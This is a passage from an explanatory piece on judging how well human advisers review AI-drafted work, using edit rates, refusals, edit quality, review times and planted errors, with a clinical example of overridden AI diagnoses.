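| Edit rate | Whether advisers ever change anything important | A low rate may mean an accurate AI, and a high one may reflect changes of style or wrong overrides |
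| Refusals | Whether advisers use their power to stop a draft | Advisers may refuse good drafts |
| Share of edits that improved the output | Whether the changes advisers make help clients | It leaves out errors in drafts that advisers didn't edit |

Rejecting an AI's recommendations can look like careful checking even when most of the rejections are mistakes. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians' first diagnoses differed from the AI's recommendation in 499 cases. They were right in 96% of the 395 cases where they accepted the recommendation, but in only 32% of the 104 where they rejected it.

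The share of edits that improved the output is the most informative of the four records, but also the most expensive, because another expert has to compare the versions without knowing which one came from the AI. A careless adviser can still score well on it. An adviser who reviews 1,000 drafts, 20 of them wrong, and corrects two of the wrong ones but edits nothing else scores 100% while missing 90% of the errors.

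Advisers can also game any record that becomes a target. They can reword a sentence in every draft if the firm rewards a high edit rate, or leave drafts open without reading them to meet a minimum review time.

Records of edit rates and review times are much more useful together, especially alongside results from planted errors. Suppose two advisers each edit 2% of their drafts. One typically spends 12 minutes on a draft and catches 31 of 50 planted errors, while the other spends 40 seconds and catches 4. The first adviser's low edit rate probably means that the AI makes few errors, while the second adviser's approval is mostly a formality.
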